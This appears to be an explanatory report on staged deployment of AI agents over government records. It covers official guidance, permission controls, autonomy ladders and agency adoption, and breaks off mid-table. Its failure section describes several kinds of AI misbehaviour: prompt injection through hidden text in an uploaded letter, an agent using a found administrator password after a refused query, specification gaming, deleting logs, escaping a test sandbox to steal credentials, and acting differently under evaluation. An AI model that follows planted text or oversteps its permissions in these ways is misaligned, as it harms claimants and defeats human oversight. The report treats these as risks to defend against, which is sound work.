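# Staged deployment of tool-using AI agents over sensitive government data

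## What these agents are, what data they touch and how they fail

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal that a person has set. Governments are beginning to run agents on their own records. An agent may open a case file, run a command on a server, correct an address or send a letter to a citizen. For example, agents from the software company Salesforce are to automate benefits verification at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, according to ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?*.

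Staged deployment means granting an agent authority in steps. In each stage, the agent may use a fixed set of data, tools and actions without asking, and the agency widens that set only when the record from the current stage supports it. An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do before a person must approve. The level describes permission, not ability, so a very capable model can run at a low level, and a careless agency can let a poor model run at a high one.

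### The official guidance

A handful of government documents come up repeatedly in this field, and none is binding in its own right. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) has the most signatories. The Directorate's cyber security centre wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is advice for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry.

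The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* is also guidance, written for federal public servants. A department that follows it must still check whether the separate Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) published an addendum on agentic AI to its AI technical standard on 4 June. The DTA describes the addendum as best-practice guidance, and existing legislation and policies still bind Australian agencies.

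Singapore moved first, launching a governance framework for AI agents on 22 January, according to its digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The current text is version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in May and amended in June. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

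*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published on 16 October by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). It is mainly for companies that train and evaluate highly capable models, but the three agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers, such as a government department that runs an agent. US agencies have used "super intelligence" or "SI" to mean AI since the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a NIST blog post from later in October, sets out ten principles for giving each agent an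 identity separate from the people it works for. NIST accepts that today's standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten (Biometric Update, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*).

### The working loop

A chatbot receives text and returns text. If a caseworker asks one how to correct a claimant's address, it explains how, but the caseworker has to make the correction. An agent contains the same sort of model, with software around it that turns certain outputs into actions. The Government of Canada draws a similar distinction between generative AI, which can describe a task, and agentic AI, which can attempt it.

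An agent works in a loop. A person sets a goal, such as "find out whether this claimant's income has changed". The surrounding software gives the model that goal, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model then produces a tool call, which is one request to outside software, such as a database query, a shell command or an email. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then chooses another step, and the loop continues until the model reports that the goal is met, reaches a limit or passes the case to a person. Many agents also have a memory, which stores information from one task for use in later ones.

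Because an agent uses each result to choose its next step, a wrong figure at the second step can end up in the letter and the payment. The model also receives results as text in the same stream as its instructions, so it may treat sentences in a document as orders. One considerable advantage is that the model can reach a database only through requests that ordinary software carries out, which leaves room to check each request first.

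Most of the controls used in staged deployment belong in that gap. A policy decision point is software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. It can enforce least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, and only while the task lasts. An approval gate holds an action until a named person accepts or refuses it. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent's commands can reach live systems or outside networks only by permitted routes. The action log records every tool call, approval and result, and is stored where the agent cannot change it. An agency can also run an agent in shadow mode, in which the agent proposes actions on real cases and the agency compares them with staff decisions without carrying them out. The accountable owner is the named official who answers for what the agent does, and the authorising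 official formally accepts the security risk of running the system.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Its action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Its autonomy is its freedom to decide how to reach a goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved. An agent can have much of one and little of the other. For example, an agent that can only read files may be free to choose which ones, while an agent that can move money may have to follow a written procedure and have a person confirm each payment. A "computer use" agent, whose main tool is an ordinary computer and browser, has about as wide an action-space as a person at the same desk, so an agency will find it hard to limit.

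*Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, a September 2026 opinion article in FedScoop, argues that the distinction that matters for government is between a system that, for example, summarises a policy memo and one that receives credentials, executes code, changes records or starts transactions. This seems right as a rough distinction, though reading alone can do serious harm when the files are sensitive enough.

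### Data, sorted by harm

Sensitive government data is personal, law-enforcement, commercial, security or classified information whose disclosure, alteration or loss would cause harm. It overlaps with mission data, the data an agency needs to do its own job, such as case files, inspection records or intelligence reports. Some mission data is not sensitive, such as a benefits agency's public table of payment rates.

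The three harms in the definition follow US law, which defines a cybersecurity incident in terms of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Disclosure is a failure of confidentiality, alteration a failure of integrity, and loss a failure of availability. NIST, NSA and CISA quote the statutory definition.

| Kind of data | Harm from disclosure | Harm from alteration | Harm from loss |
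|---|---|---|---|
| Personal (claims, medical letters, bank details) | Identity theft; a violent ex-partner learns an address | Wrong payment or wrongful refusal | Claimants go unpaid or must prove their case again |
| Law enforcement (fraud files, informants' names) | Suspects learn of the inquiry; informants face reprisals | An innocent person becomes a suspect | Prosecutions collapse |
| Commercial (bids, employers' payrolls) | Rivals profit; firms grow reluctant to supply data | A contract goes to the wrong bidder | Purchasing stalls |
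| Security (passwords, network plans) | Attackers gain a way in | An intruder acquires rights, or staff lose theirs | Staff cannot restore systems |
| Classified (intelligence reports) | Sources and operations come into danger | Ministers act on false information | Warnings arrive late |

The same record can rank high in one column and low in another. Disclosing the payment rates harms nobody, but one wrong digit in them would corrupt every payment the agency makes. An agent can cause the harms of disclosure with only read access and some way to pass on what it reads. The other harms mostly require the ability to write, delete or run commands.

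An agent also accumulates sensitive data, because users' prompts, retrieved documents and the secret keys to its tools collect in one system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that this makes the system an attractive target. The DTA also identifies a risk that agents retain more data than they need, which may then leak from one workflow into another.

Official guidance differs on whether agents should handle sensitive government data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, six agencies in all, tell organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The DTA expects gains in high-volume, rules-based government work, and its deputy chief executive mentions collating the information that staff need to approve applications. The Government of Canada lists checking applications against eligibility rules and retrieving the relevant files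 among the possible uses, with public servants making the decisions. An agency that lets an agent open case files has therefore already gone beyond the six agencies' advice. Yet the six also recommend phased deployment, with access and autonomy that grow over time, and human approval of high-impact actions. These recommendations would be of little use if every task stayed low-risk, so the advice is best read as a starting position for organisations that have not yet built the controls.

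### The example agency

Consider a benefits agency, invented for the purpose, that pays income support to households. It handles 1,000 cases a day, most of them changes of circumstance: a new job, a new address, a child who has left home. In each case the agent makes eight reads. It opens the claim, the identity record, the household record, the wage data, the bank details, earlier decisions, the documents that the claimant has uploaded, and the rules in force. It then sends one letter and makes one record update. In 50 of the cases it must also change a payment. The day's total is

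1,000 × (8 + 1 + 1) + 50 = 10,050 tool calls.

Of these, 8,000 are reads and change nothing. The other 2,050 are 1,000 letters, 1,000 record updates and the 50 payment changes, so one call in 201 changes a payment. Over an eight-hour day the agent makes about 21 calls a minute, far more than any official could read one by one.

A high-impact action is one that would do serious harm if wrong, is hard to reverse, or affects a person's rights, money or safety. The payment changes clearly qualify. The other actions are harder to classify than they appear from the totals. Staff can easily reverse a record update if the old value survives, but they can't take back a letter once it has been sent, and a letter that refuses a claim affects the claimant's rights.

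### Four kinds of failure

In an honest error, the agent pursues the right goal but gets a fact or a step wrong. For example, if the wage service returns a blank for March, the model might make up a plausible figure instead of stopping, then enter it in the record and quote it in the letter. This is usually called hallucination. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain that developers typically train models to produce text like the text people rate highly, not to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Giving a model access to the records does not solve the problem, because it may still rely on what it learned in training, often without any sign of this in the output.

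At the agency's volume, even an error rate of one call in 1,000 would produce about ten wrong calls a day. Each case takes ten calls, so if errors were independent, about 1% of cases (1 − 0.999¹⁰) would have at least one. With one wrong call in 100, the share would rise to between 9 and 10%. Real errors will cluster, because a fault in one employer's wage data affects everyone who works there, so the number of affected cases may vary considerably from day to day.

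An agent can also misread its task while getting every fact right. For example, a manager might tell the agent to "clear the incomplete claims by Friday", meaning that it should write to the claimants and ask for the missing documents. The agent closes the claims instead. It has permission to make each record update, and each letter names the missing document accurately. IMDA calls misinterpreting what the user intended semantic misalignment. A related fault is specification gaming, in which an agent meets the letter of its goal by a shortcut that defeats the purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the hypothetical example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which turns off security updates because they require reboots. The action log is of limited help in catching either fault, because every call in it may look correct.

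Outsiders can also manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. At the benefits agency, a fraudster uploads a doctor's letter to a stranger's claim. The letter includes instructions, in white type on a white page, for any automated reader to replace the bank account on file with another. The agent opens the letter as one of its eight reads and makes the change. The fraudster needs no access to the payment system because the agent already has it. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a trusted party with many to act on their behalf. Because the change is made under the agent's own identity, the log looks normal and the fraud is detected late. Defences exist, chiefly limits on where data may flow, but simply telling the model to be careful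 is not one of them.

Finally, an agent may go beyond its task without being prompted to. Suppose an agent needs a claimant's address history, but the register refuses the query because the agent doesn't have permission to see it. The agent finds an administrator's password in a caseworker's old note, uses it to log in, gets the address history and completes the case. It has broken into a government system, even though the claimant receives the correct payment.

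NIST, NSA and CISA have coined the term "SI control incident" for failures of this sort. An agent causes one when it takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator uses to define the task or maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The definition therefore excludes prompt injection and the behaviour of a model that somebody has deliberately backdoored. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

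NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to design their controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. The opinion article in FedScoop cites a July 2026 intrusion in which an agent escaped its test environment, reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole credentials there. That agent was being tested for its hacking ability, so the episode shows that such conduct is possible but is poor evidence of how often an agent handling address changes in a benefits office would do anything similar.

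The boundaries between the four kinds are not sharp. NIST and its partners count breaches of implicit policies as control incidents, so the wrongful closure of incomplete claims might qualify too, if everyone at the agency takes it for granted that no one loses a claim over a missing form. One of the Government of Canada's case studies cannot be assigned to any one kind. During a surge in demand, an agent meant to draft replies began to trigger the closure of service tickets, because the ticketing software could mark a ticket as resolved after certain replies. The software around the model was at least as much at fault as the model.

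Sorting the failures is still useful, because an agency learns about each kind in a different way. A few thousand ordinary cases will give a fair estimate of the rate of honest error, but almost no information about prompt injection, which depends on whether somebody attacks and how skilfully, and little about a model that oversteps only when it meets a refusal.

### Five families of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners group the risks differently, into five families based roughly on which part of the system is weak. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job requires. In the agencies' scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all that access, and alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Design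 and configuration risks come from choices made before the agent starts work. One example is checking permissions only at start-up instead of at every call, which lets an attacker exploit a permission that should have lapsed. Another is leaving one agent's environment open to the next.

Behaviour risks cover specification gaming, deception, unforeseen capabilities and malicious exploitation. For example, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software patches to apply one and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Structural risks stem from the connections among agents, tools and outside services. If one agent under strain produces a false output and the next treats it as correct, the error spreads. Accountability risks arise after something has gone wrong. If several agents helped approve a payment and the logs are fragmented,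 staff may be unable to establish which component caused the mistake or who should answer for it.

A failure of any of the four kinds can involve several of these families. The doctor's letter with the white type is a case of manipulation, which the agencies would file under behaviour. But the theft succeeds because the agent could change a bank account with no further check, which is a matter of privilege and design, and the claimant's chance of getting the money back depends on whether the agency can reconstruct what happened. Of the five families, an agency has the most direct control over privilege, which affects every kind of failure. An agent without the power to change bank details cannot misdirect a payment through error, misunderstanding, injection or its own initiative, although it can still mislead the official who has that power.

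## The stages of deployment and where agencies stand

An agency controls an AI agent's access more directly than anything else about the agent, so it can choose the order in which to grant that access. The six stages in the table below combine steps that official bodies and private authors mostly recommend separately. For instance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing agents in a sandbox before live use, then deploying them in phases with steadily wider access. The Government of Canada advises departments to start in a controlled environment and keep agents read-only where possible, adding the power to send, update or publish only for the step that needs it.

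The last column gives the number of approvals that staff at the example benefits agency would have to consider each day.

| Stage | Data | Tools | Actions without asking | Approvals a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Invented claims, copy of the rules | Imitations of the live tools | Anything inside the sandbox | 0 |
| Shadow mode | Real case files | Live read tools; write tools that only record requests | Reading | 0 |
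| Read-only use | Real case files | Live read tools; a summary screen for caseworkers | Reading and summarising | 0 |
| Drafting with approval | Real case files | Letter, record and payment tools behind an approval gate | Reading and preparing drafts | 2,050 |
| Reversible actions without approval | Real case files | As above, with record updates outside the gate | Record updates that staff can restore | 1,050 |
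| Wider authority | Real case files | As above, with routine letters outside the gate | Routine letters as well | 150 |

### From invented claims to live letters

In the sandbox, the benefits agency gives the agent 1,000 invented claims and imitations of the agency's databases, letter system and payment system. The agent can then make all 10,050 tool calls of a normal day without affecting a real household. Staff can hide instructions in a fake doctor's letter, or leave a fake administrator's password in an old case note, and watch what the agent does. The agent will probably do better in the sandbox than on live work, because invented claims contain only the oddities their authors thought of.

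In shadow mode, the agent works on the day's real claims instead of invented ones. Caseworkers decide each case as usual, without seeing the agent's output, while the agent works through the same cases. It makes its 8,000 reads as it would in live use. When it tries to send a letter, update a record or change a payment, the policy decision point stores the request and returns a placeholder result so the agent can continue. By the end of the day, the agency has 2,050 proposed actions to compare with what its staff did.

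The comparison has to account for caseworkers' mistakes too. Suppose the agent and the caseworkers disagree on 40 of the 1,000 cases. A reviewer who doesn't know which answer came from which might find the agent wrong in 22 cases and the caseworker wrong in 18. If the agency counted every disagreement against the agent, it would put the error rate at 4% instead of 2.2%. Even 2.2% leaves out cases where the agent and the caseworker make the same mistake, so the reviewer also needs a sample of the cases on which they agree. Evidence about rare actions builds up slowly, since twenty working days yield 20,000 cases but only 1,000 payment changes.

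Shadow mode can't test what would follow from the agent's actions. If the agent proposes a letter asking for a missing payslip, no letter goes out, so nobody learns whether the claimant would have understood it or what the agent would have done with the reply. Shadow mode also carries risk, even though the agent changes nothing in the records. The agent makes eight reads per case, seven of a real household's information and one of the rules in force, so it opens 7,000 pieces of personal information a day. The agency therefore takes on most of the confidentiality risk at this stage, well before it gets any useful work from the agent, and it needs its data-flow limits and action log in place before shadow mode begins.

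In read-only use, caseworkers see the agent's output for the first time. The agent reads the file and writes a summary, and the caseworker does everything else. The agent reads as much as it did in shadow mode, but its mistakes can now affect a claimant if the caseworker relies on them. The Government of Canada warns that busy staff may come to treat an agent's recommendations or rankings as decisions. One of its remedies is to have experts periodically do some of the agent's tasks by hand and compare the results, which amounts to returning to shadow mode for a sample of cases.

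In the drafting-with-approval stage, the agent gains tools that can send letters, update records and change payments. It prepares each action, and a person must approve it before it takes effect. At the benefits agency this means 2,050 decisions a day, or a little over four a minute. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, as Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. The approval requirement also has to cover side effects. To prevent the accidental ticket closures in its case study, the Government of Canada would remove the agent's ability to send final replies or change a ticket's status, and the software would automatically pause the agent if it tried.

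Next, the agency can stop requiring approval for actions that are easy to undo. The Government of Canada calls for a review step whenever an agent's action would alter a system's state, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and trivial to reverse. If the benefits agency keeps the old value of every field, most of the 1,000 daily record updates may pass this test, which would reduce approvals to about 1,050. But actions are often reversible only for a while. Staff can restore an old bank account number in seconds, though this doesn't recover a payment already sent to the new account. Updates to bank details should therefore still require approval.

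With wider authority, the agent can take some actions on its own that the agency cannot undo. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 daily letters are routine, such as acknowledgements and requests for a missing payslip. If the agent may send these on its own, staff still approve 100 letters and 50 payment changes a day. Later the agency might let the agent make small payment increases up to a fixed cap, while keeping refusals and reductions for its staff. The agency can also stop permanently at any stage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to widen an agent's scope and when to withdraw autonomy after failures.

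### Published ladders

Sheridan and Verplank published a well-known scale of autonomy levels in 1978, in a technical report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Recent authors have adapted the idea to AI agents. The Government of Canada describes four levels using the example of scheduling a meeting. At the lowest level, software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the highest, the agent watches for changes in people's availability, reschedules within set limits and passes exceptions to a person. These levels illustrate what autonomy means and are not a formal scale for approving systems.

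The other ladders come from outside government. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an independent technical report, defines five readiness levels for agents in large organisations. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose five "allowed autonomy levels" for their employer, the oil company ExxonMobil. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) also has five levels, numbered 0 to 4. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) covers agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. It uses a grid instead of a ladder, with types of tool down one side and the development, staging and production environments across the top. Staging here means a rehearsal copy of the live system.

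| Stage | Government of Canada | Sure | Zheng and colleagues | Cuneo and colleagues | Podala Narasimha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | None | 0, experimental | None | None | Development: changes automatic, deletions need approval |
| Shadow mode | None | None | None | None | None |
| Read-only use | 1, assistive | 1, assisted | A1, runs single tasks on request; A2, advises | 0, assist; 1, recommend | "Observe" tools: automatic everywhere |
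| Drafting with approval | 2, semi-autonomous | 2, supervised | A3, acts under supervision | 2, act with approval | "Propose" tools: automatic, person reviews the result; changes in production need approval |
| Reversible actions without approval | 3, high autonomy | 3, controlled | A3 again | 3, bounded autonomous | Staging: changes automatic, with notice to staff |
| Wider authority | 4, adaptive autonomy | 4, assured | A4, pursues goals within limits; A5, acts under policy alone | 4, high-authority autonomous | None in production; deletions blocked |
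| Testing | Illustration only | Invented cases | Two deployed systems, no comparison | Fictional bank | No measurements |

The matches are loose, particularly lower down the table. Cuneo and colleagues would let an agent at their level 3 take a defined class of consequential actions, whether or not anyone could reverse them. For A3, Zheng and colleagues accept human approval, reversibility or some other means of limiting the damage, so an agent that waits for permission before sending each letter and one that freely edits records could both qualify. Telling an authorising official that an agent is "at level 3" therefore means little without a list of the actions it may take.

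None of the five ladders includes shadow mode. This is understandable, since the levels describe permissions, and an agent in shadow mode has permission only to read. But an agency that adopts one of these ladders as its deployment plan could move an agent from a sandbox to caseworkers' screens without first comparing the agent's proposals with staff decisions on real cases.

There is very little evidence that any of the ladders makes agents safer. Only Zheng and colleagues apply their levels to systems in use. They regard two ExxonMobil deployments as showing that the framework manages risk effectively, but they work for the company and don't compare the deployments with similar systems run without the framework. Sure scores an agent before and after adding his controls, and its scores rise sharply, but he says the cases are illustrative scenarios. Cuneo and colleagues say they have not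 validated their method empirically. Podala Narasimha reports no attack-success rates or running costs and leaves the experiments to future work. Other proposals also lack experimental results. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages using an email agent that it does not present as a production system. The opinion article in FedScoop suggests three levels of authority, the second of which is limited to reversible actions.

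These proposals seem to agree on the important boundaries, between reading and acting, and between acting with approval and without it. But agreement among proposals is weak evidence that the boundaries are right, especially when they draw on one another. Cuneo and colleagues, for example, cite Zheng and colleagues.

### Permission and ability

Zheng and colleagues rate an agent's technical capability on one scale, from C1 to C5, and its autonomy on another. The capability rating sets the highest level of autonomy that an organisation may consider. The organisation then decides whether it would accept the risk at that level, given the possible harm, whether staff could reverse it and who would answer for it. If it would not, it considers the next level down. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where a person starts every task, the organisation should redesign the system.

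Both ExxonMobil systems operate one level below their ability. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and carry out the whole job (C4), but the company runs it under supervision (A3) because an uncontrolled repair could corrupt other systems that depend on the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks (C3) but only gives advice (A2), partly because nobody can reverse a sizing mistake once the equipment is down a well.

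A government agency has a further reason to keep an agent's permissions separate from its abilities, because the supplier may replace the underlying model with a better one at short notice. If permissions grew with ability, the agent would gain power over claimants' payments without any official deciding that it should. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a mechanism to prevent this drift, so that an agent approved for low-risk tasks cannot move into riskier ones by itself.

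More ability can even be a reason for tighter limits. FedScoop reports that OpenAI rates its GPT-6 Astra model as critical in cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Such a model might summarise claims better than its predecessor, but it would also be better at getting around a refused query. Conversely, an agency could reasonably let a weak model act alone on a very narrow task, such as sending a standard acknowledgement when a form arrives.

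### One agent, several stages

A deployment stage applies to each action more than to the agent as a whole. Cuneo and colleagues classify each action separately. In their fictional bank, an assistant reads a client's accounts and bills without asking but needs the client's approval for each payment. Podala Narasimha also varies the permission by environment. An agent may change a program freely in development, must notify staff when it does so in staging, and needs approval in production.

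At the benefits agency, a single case could span three stages. When a claimant reports a new job and a new address, the agent reads the file without asking for approval, corrects the address under its permission for reversible actions, and drafts a payment reduction that waits for an official. If the agency has just started using the agent for changes to household records, it might run those in shadow mode at the same time. Setting a level for each type of action is more useful than setting one for the whole agent, which would either waste staff time on every address correction or leave payments unprotected.

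Permissions that are safe individually can cause harm in combination. Suppose the benefits agency lets its agent correct addresses, because staff can restore them, and send routine letters, because they seldom do harm. Someone who persuades the agent to change a woman's address can then wait for her next letter, which may contain her name, claim number and income. Restoring the old address afterwards does not get the letter back. Cuneo and colleagues therefore want authorisation decisions to cover the order in which an agent may take actions and the total exposure those actions create. The agency could, for example, require approval for any letter sent soon after a change of address.

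### The low-risk limit

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to phase in autonomy, but also to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The two pieces of advice are compatible if organisations phase in autonomy only within low-risk work. For example, an agent that answers questions about office equipment could progress from suggesting an order to placing it without touching a sensitive file. The advice to stop low-risk agents from drifting into riskier activities fits this strict reading. But the six agencies also want organisations to keep high-risk agents in separate domains, which would be unnecessary if everyone observed the limit. It is therefore plausible to read the limit as a starting position, but the wording does not settle the matter.

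The strict reading would rule out nearly everything for the benefits agency, because the rules in force are the only non-sensitive item among the eight that the agent reads in each case. The agent could become a search tool for benefit rules, but it would never work as a caseworker outside the sandbox.

There is a good case for accepting that result. Staged deployment relies heavily on reversibility, but no one can reverse a disclosure, and the agent already has access to real files in shadow mode. Staging also assumes that an agent's behavior in one stage helps predict its behavior in the next. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, and that security tools and standards for agents are still immature. An agency may also have safer ways to get the same benefit. The six agencies suggest considering other solutions for repetitive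 work, including dropping low-value processes. If most of the benefits agency's cases follow fixed rules, ordinary software might process them without the risk that a sentence in a doctor's letter will redirect a payment.

Supporters of staged use can reply that government has most to gain from using agents on sensitive work, and that an agency that limits them to harmless tasks will learn little about how they handle case files. The line between sensitive and harmless work is also hard to draw. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave the hypothetical example of a military system with separate access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans. The system could combine them into an assessment of which units are vulnerable, even though no single document contains one. A ban may also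 push staff towards tools that nobody controls. In the same article, Brandon Dixon, co-founder of the security company Ent, described human resources staff at a hospitality company who uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after it added an AI assistant. The concern is reasonable, although both men sell security products and one incident at a private firm is weak evidence of how civil servants would behave.

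Those who take the limit literally would need to show that staged use, with its controls working, does more harm than the process it would replace, which has its own delays, mistakes and staff who look at files they shouldn't. They would also need a test of sensitivity that agencies can apply to both single records and combinations of data. Supporters of staged use have at least as much to prove. Before an agent opens its first real file, they must show that the limits on its data hold up under deliberate attack. They must also show that results from one stage predict those in the next, and that an agent does enough better than ordinary software to justify the added risk. Neither side has shown these things, since the published ladders contain no comparative results and the joint guidance consists of recommendations and invented scenarios.

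An agency that cannot yet enforce data limits outside the model should probably follow the six agencies' advice exactly. Staged use is defensible if the agency can enforce those limits, recognises that real exposure begins in shadow mode, and has its authorising official approve that stage as carefully as a live system.

### Where agencies stand

Governments have so far announced much more than they have measured. In February 2026, for example, the US State Department's chief information officer, Kelly Fletcher, said the department was going to introduce agentic AI (FedScoop, *State Department is gearing up to ‘roll out agentic AI’*). The department's 2025 inventory of AI uses did not explicitly list any agentic tools. On 14 April its acting chief data and AI officer, Amy Ritualo, said it was still at "an exploration stage" (FedScoop, *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume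 workflows’*, 2026). She suggested that agents could help with diplomats' moves between postings, which involve families, schools, pets and dozens of computer systems, but ruled out letting them make foreign policy decisions. The department's playbook on generative AI, dated July, still described agentic systems as a plan (MeriTalk, *State Dept. Releases GenAI Playbook*, 2026).

The department does have results for StateChat, its internal chatbot. *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the trial grew from 150 testers to 8,000, and then to more than 62,000 users by June 2026. Security authorisation at the "high" level, the most demanding for unclassified federal systems, took about a year, after which StateChat could draw on internal cables and other sensitive but unclassified documents. This was a kind of staged deployment,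 and it shows that an agency can take the time to secure sensitive data before opening it to AI. But the department added users and documents without giving the tool authority to act, so the experience is relevant to read-only use at most.

In the department's own survey, 90% of regular users reported saving time, by an average of 1.6 hours a week per task. The survey relied on users' own estimates and left out people who had stopped using the tool, including, according to the playbook, some early enthusiasts. Users who saved no time commonly complained of poor answers and of output that took longer to check than the task would have taken by hand. An agency that moves to drafting with approval should expect the same problem, since its staff will then mostly be checking output.

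The Pentagon has by far the most users and agents. Its AI platform, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by the start of July, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the number of custom agents at more than 100,000, as Edwards reported in *Cameron Stanley* (2026). Staff build these agents with Agent Designer, a no-code Google tool added to the platform in March. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Google-sponsored page promoting the company's own product, gives higher figures: more than 40,000 agents in the first week and over half a million since.

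Even the lower count covers only agents that people have created, not how many they still use or what those agents may do unasked. The examples in ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* (2026) are lists of action points and drafts of award submissions, which would count as read-only use or drafting. The tool is for unclassified work, but that can include sensitive material. The US Navy has designated GenAI.mil as its service for generative AI on controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but below the level of official secrets. The designation covers the whole platform, so it does not establish that agents handle this material. If they do, the Pentagon has already passed the low-risk limit that the NSA, one of its own agencies, helped write.

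Use on classified networks is harder to establish. Stanley said on 30 June that the Pentagon was looking at taking GenAI.mil to higher classification levels, which suggests that it had not finished doing so. Yet Edwards, citing Defense One, also says the platform already hosts products from several large suppliers at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for classified systems. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and neither is about agents acting on classified records. Edwards also mentions a Pentagon pilot in which agents do part of the paperwork for security authorisations. If the pilot succeeds, authorising officials may rely on one agent's work when they decide whether to accept the risk of another.

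Claims about results come mostly from the people who built the tools. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said on 6 November that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk. He said another agent, for a World Cup security team, had cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These would be time savings of 85% and over 90%, but Hetrick's figures cover only speed. To find out whether the faster reports were as accurate, his team would have to compare them with reports that officials wrote on the same events without the agent.

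## Limiting what the agent is permitted to do

Each deployment stage is a list of permissions that the policy decision point has to enforce on every tool call, because instructions to the model cannot enforce them. Biometric Update reported NIST's position that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

### One tool call from request to effect

Suppose a claimant at the benefits agency reports a new job and a new address. A caseworker assigns the claim, number 4417, to the agent, which needs the claimant's wage data.

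The agent already has its own identity, made up of a unique identifier and a secret key that proves the identifier belongs to it. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* (August 2026) recommends giving every agent its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the person or system that operates it. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, makes the same recommendation and shows organisations how to extend their existing identity systems.

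When the model requests the wage data on claim 4417, the surrounding software adds the agent's identifier, the caseworker's name and the task to the request. The model should not supply these details itself, because a planted sentence could cause it to give a different name.

The request goes to the policy decision point. If it passes, a separate service issues a token, a short piece of data that a tool accepts as proof of permission. This token only allows reading data for claim 4417 from the wage service, and it expires after two minutes. The surrounding software presents the token to the wage service, which checks it and returns the figures for the model to read. The software never passes the token to the model, so the model cannot copy it into a letter.

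The token's short life matters because most tokens work for anyone who holds them. At 21 calls a minute, about 42 two-minute tokens would be valid at any moment, each for one service and one claim. A thief who copied a wage-service token could read one household's wages for up to two minutes, whereas a thief with a permanent key to the service could read everyone's until somebody noticed. NIST warns that developers often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession adds protection by requiring the sender to prove that it also holds a matching secret key. In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on keeping tokens out of attackers' hands.

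Stolen tokens can do more damage when they grant broad access. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent that many companies had connected to their customer databases. The tokens granted wide access that few people had reviewed, and the attackers used them to take data from more than 700 organisations, according to Kovalsky in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*. They then searched that data for more credentials. Kovalsky works for Netskope, which sells security products, but the FBI and CISA also issued a joint advisory about the incident.

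### Three sets of rights

The rules at the policy decision point should give the agent only those rights that the user, the agent and the task all have. In symbols:

effective permission = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's rights

The sign ∩ means intersection, so an action must be in all three sets. For claim 4417, the rule works out as follows.

| Request | Caseworker may | Agent may | Task includes it | Result |
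|---|---|---|---|---|
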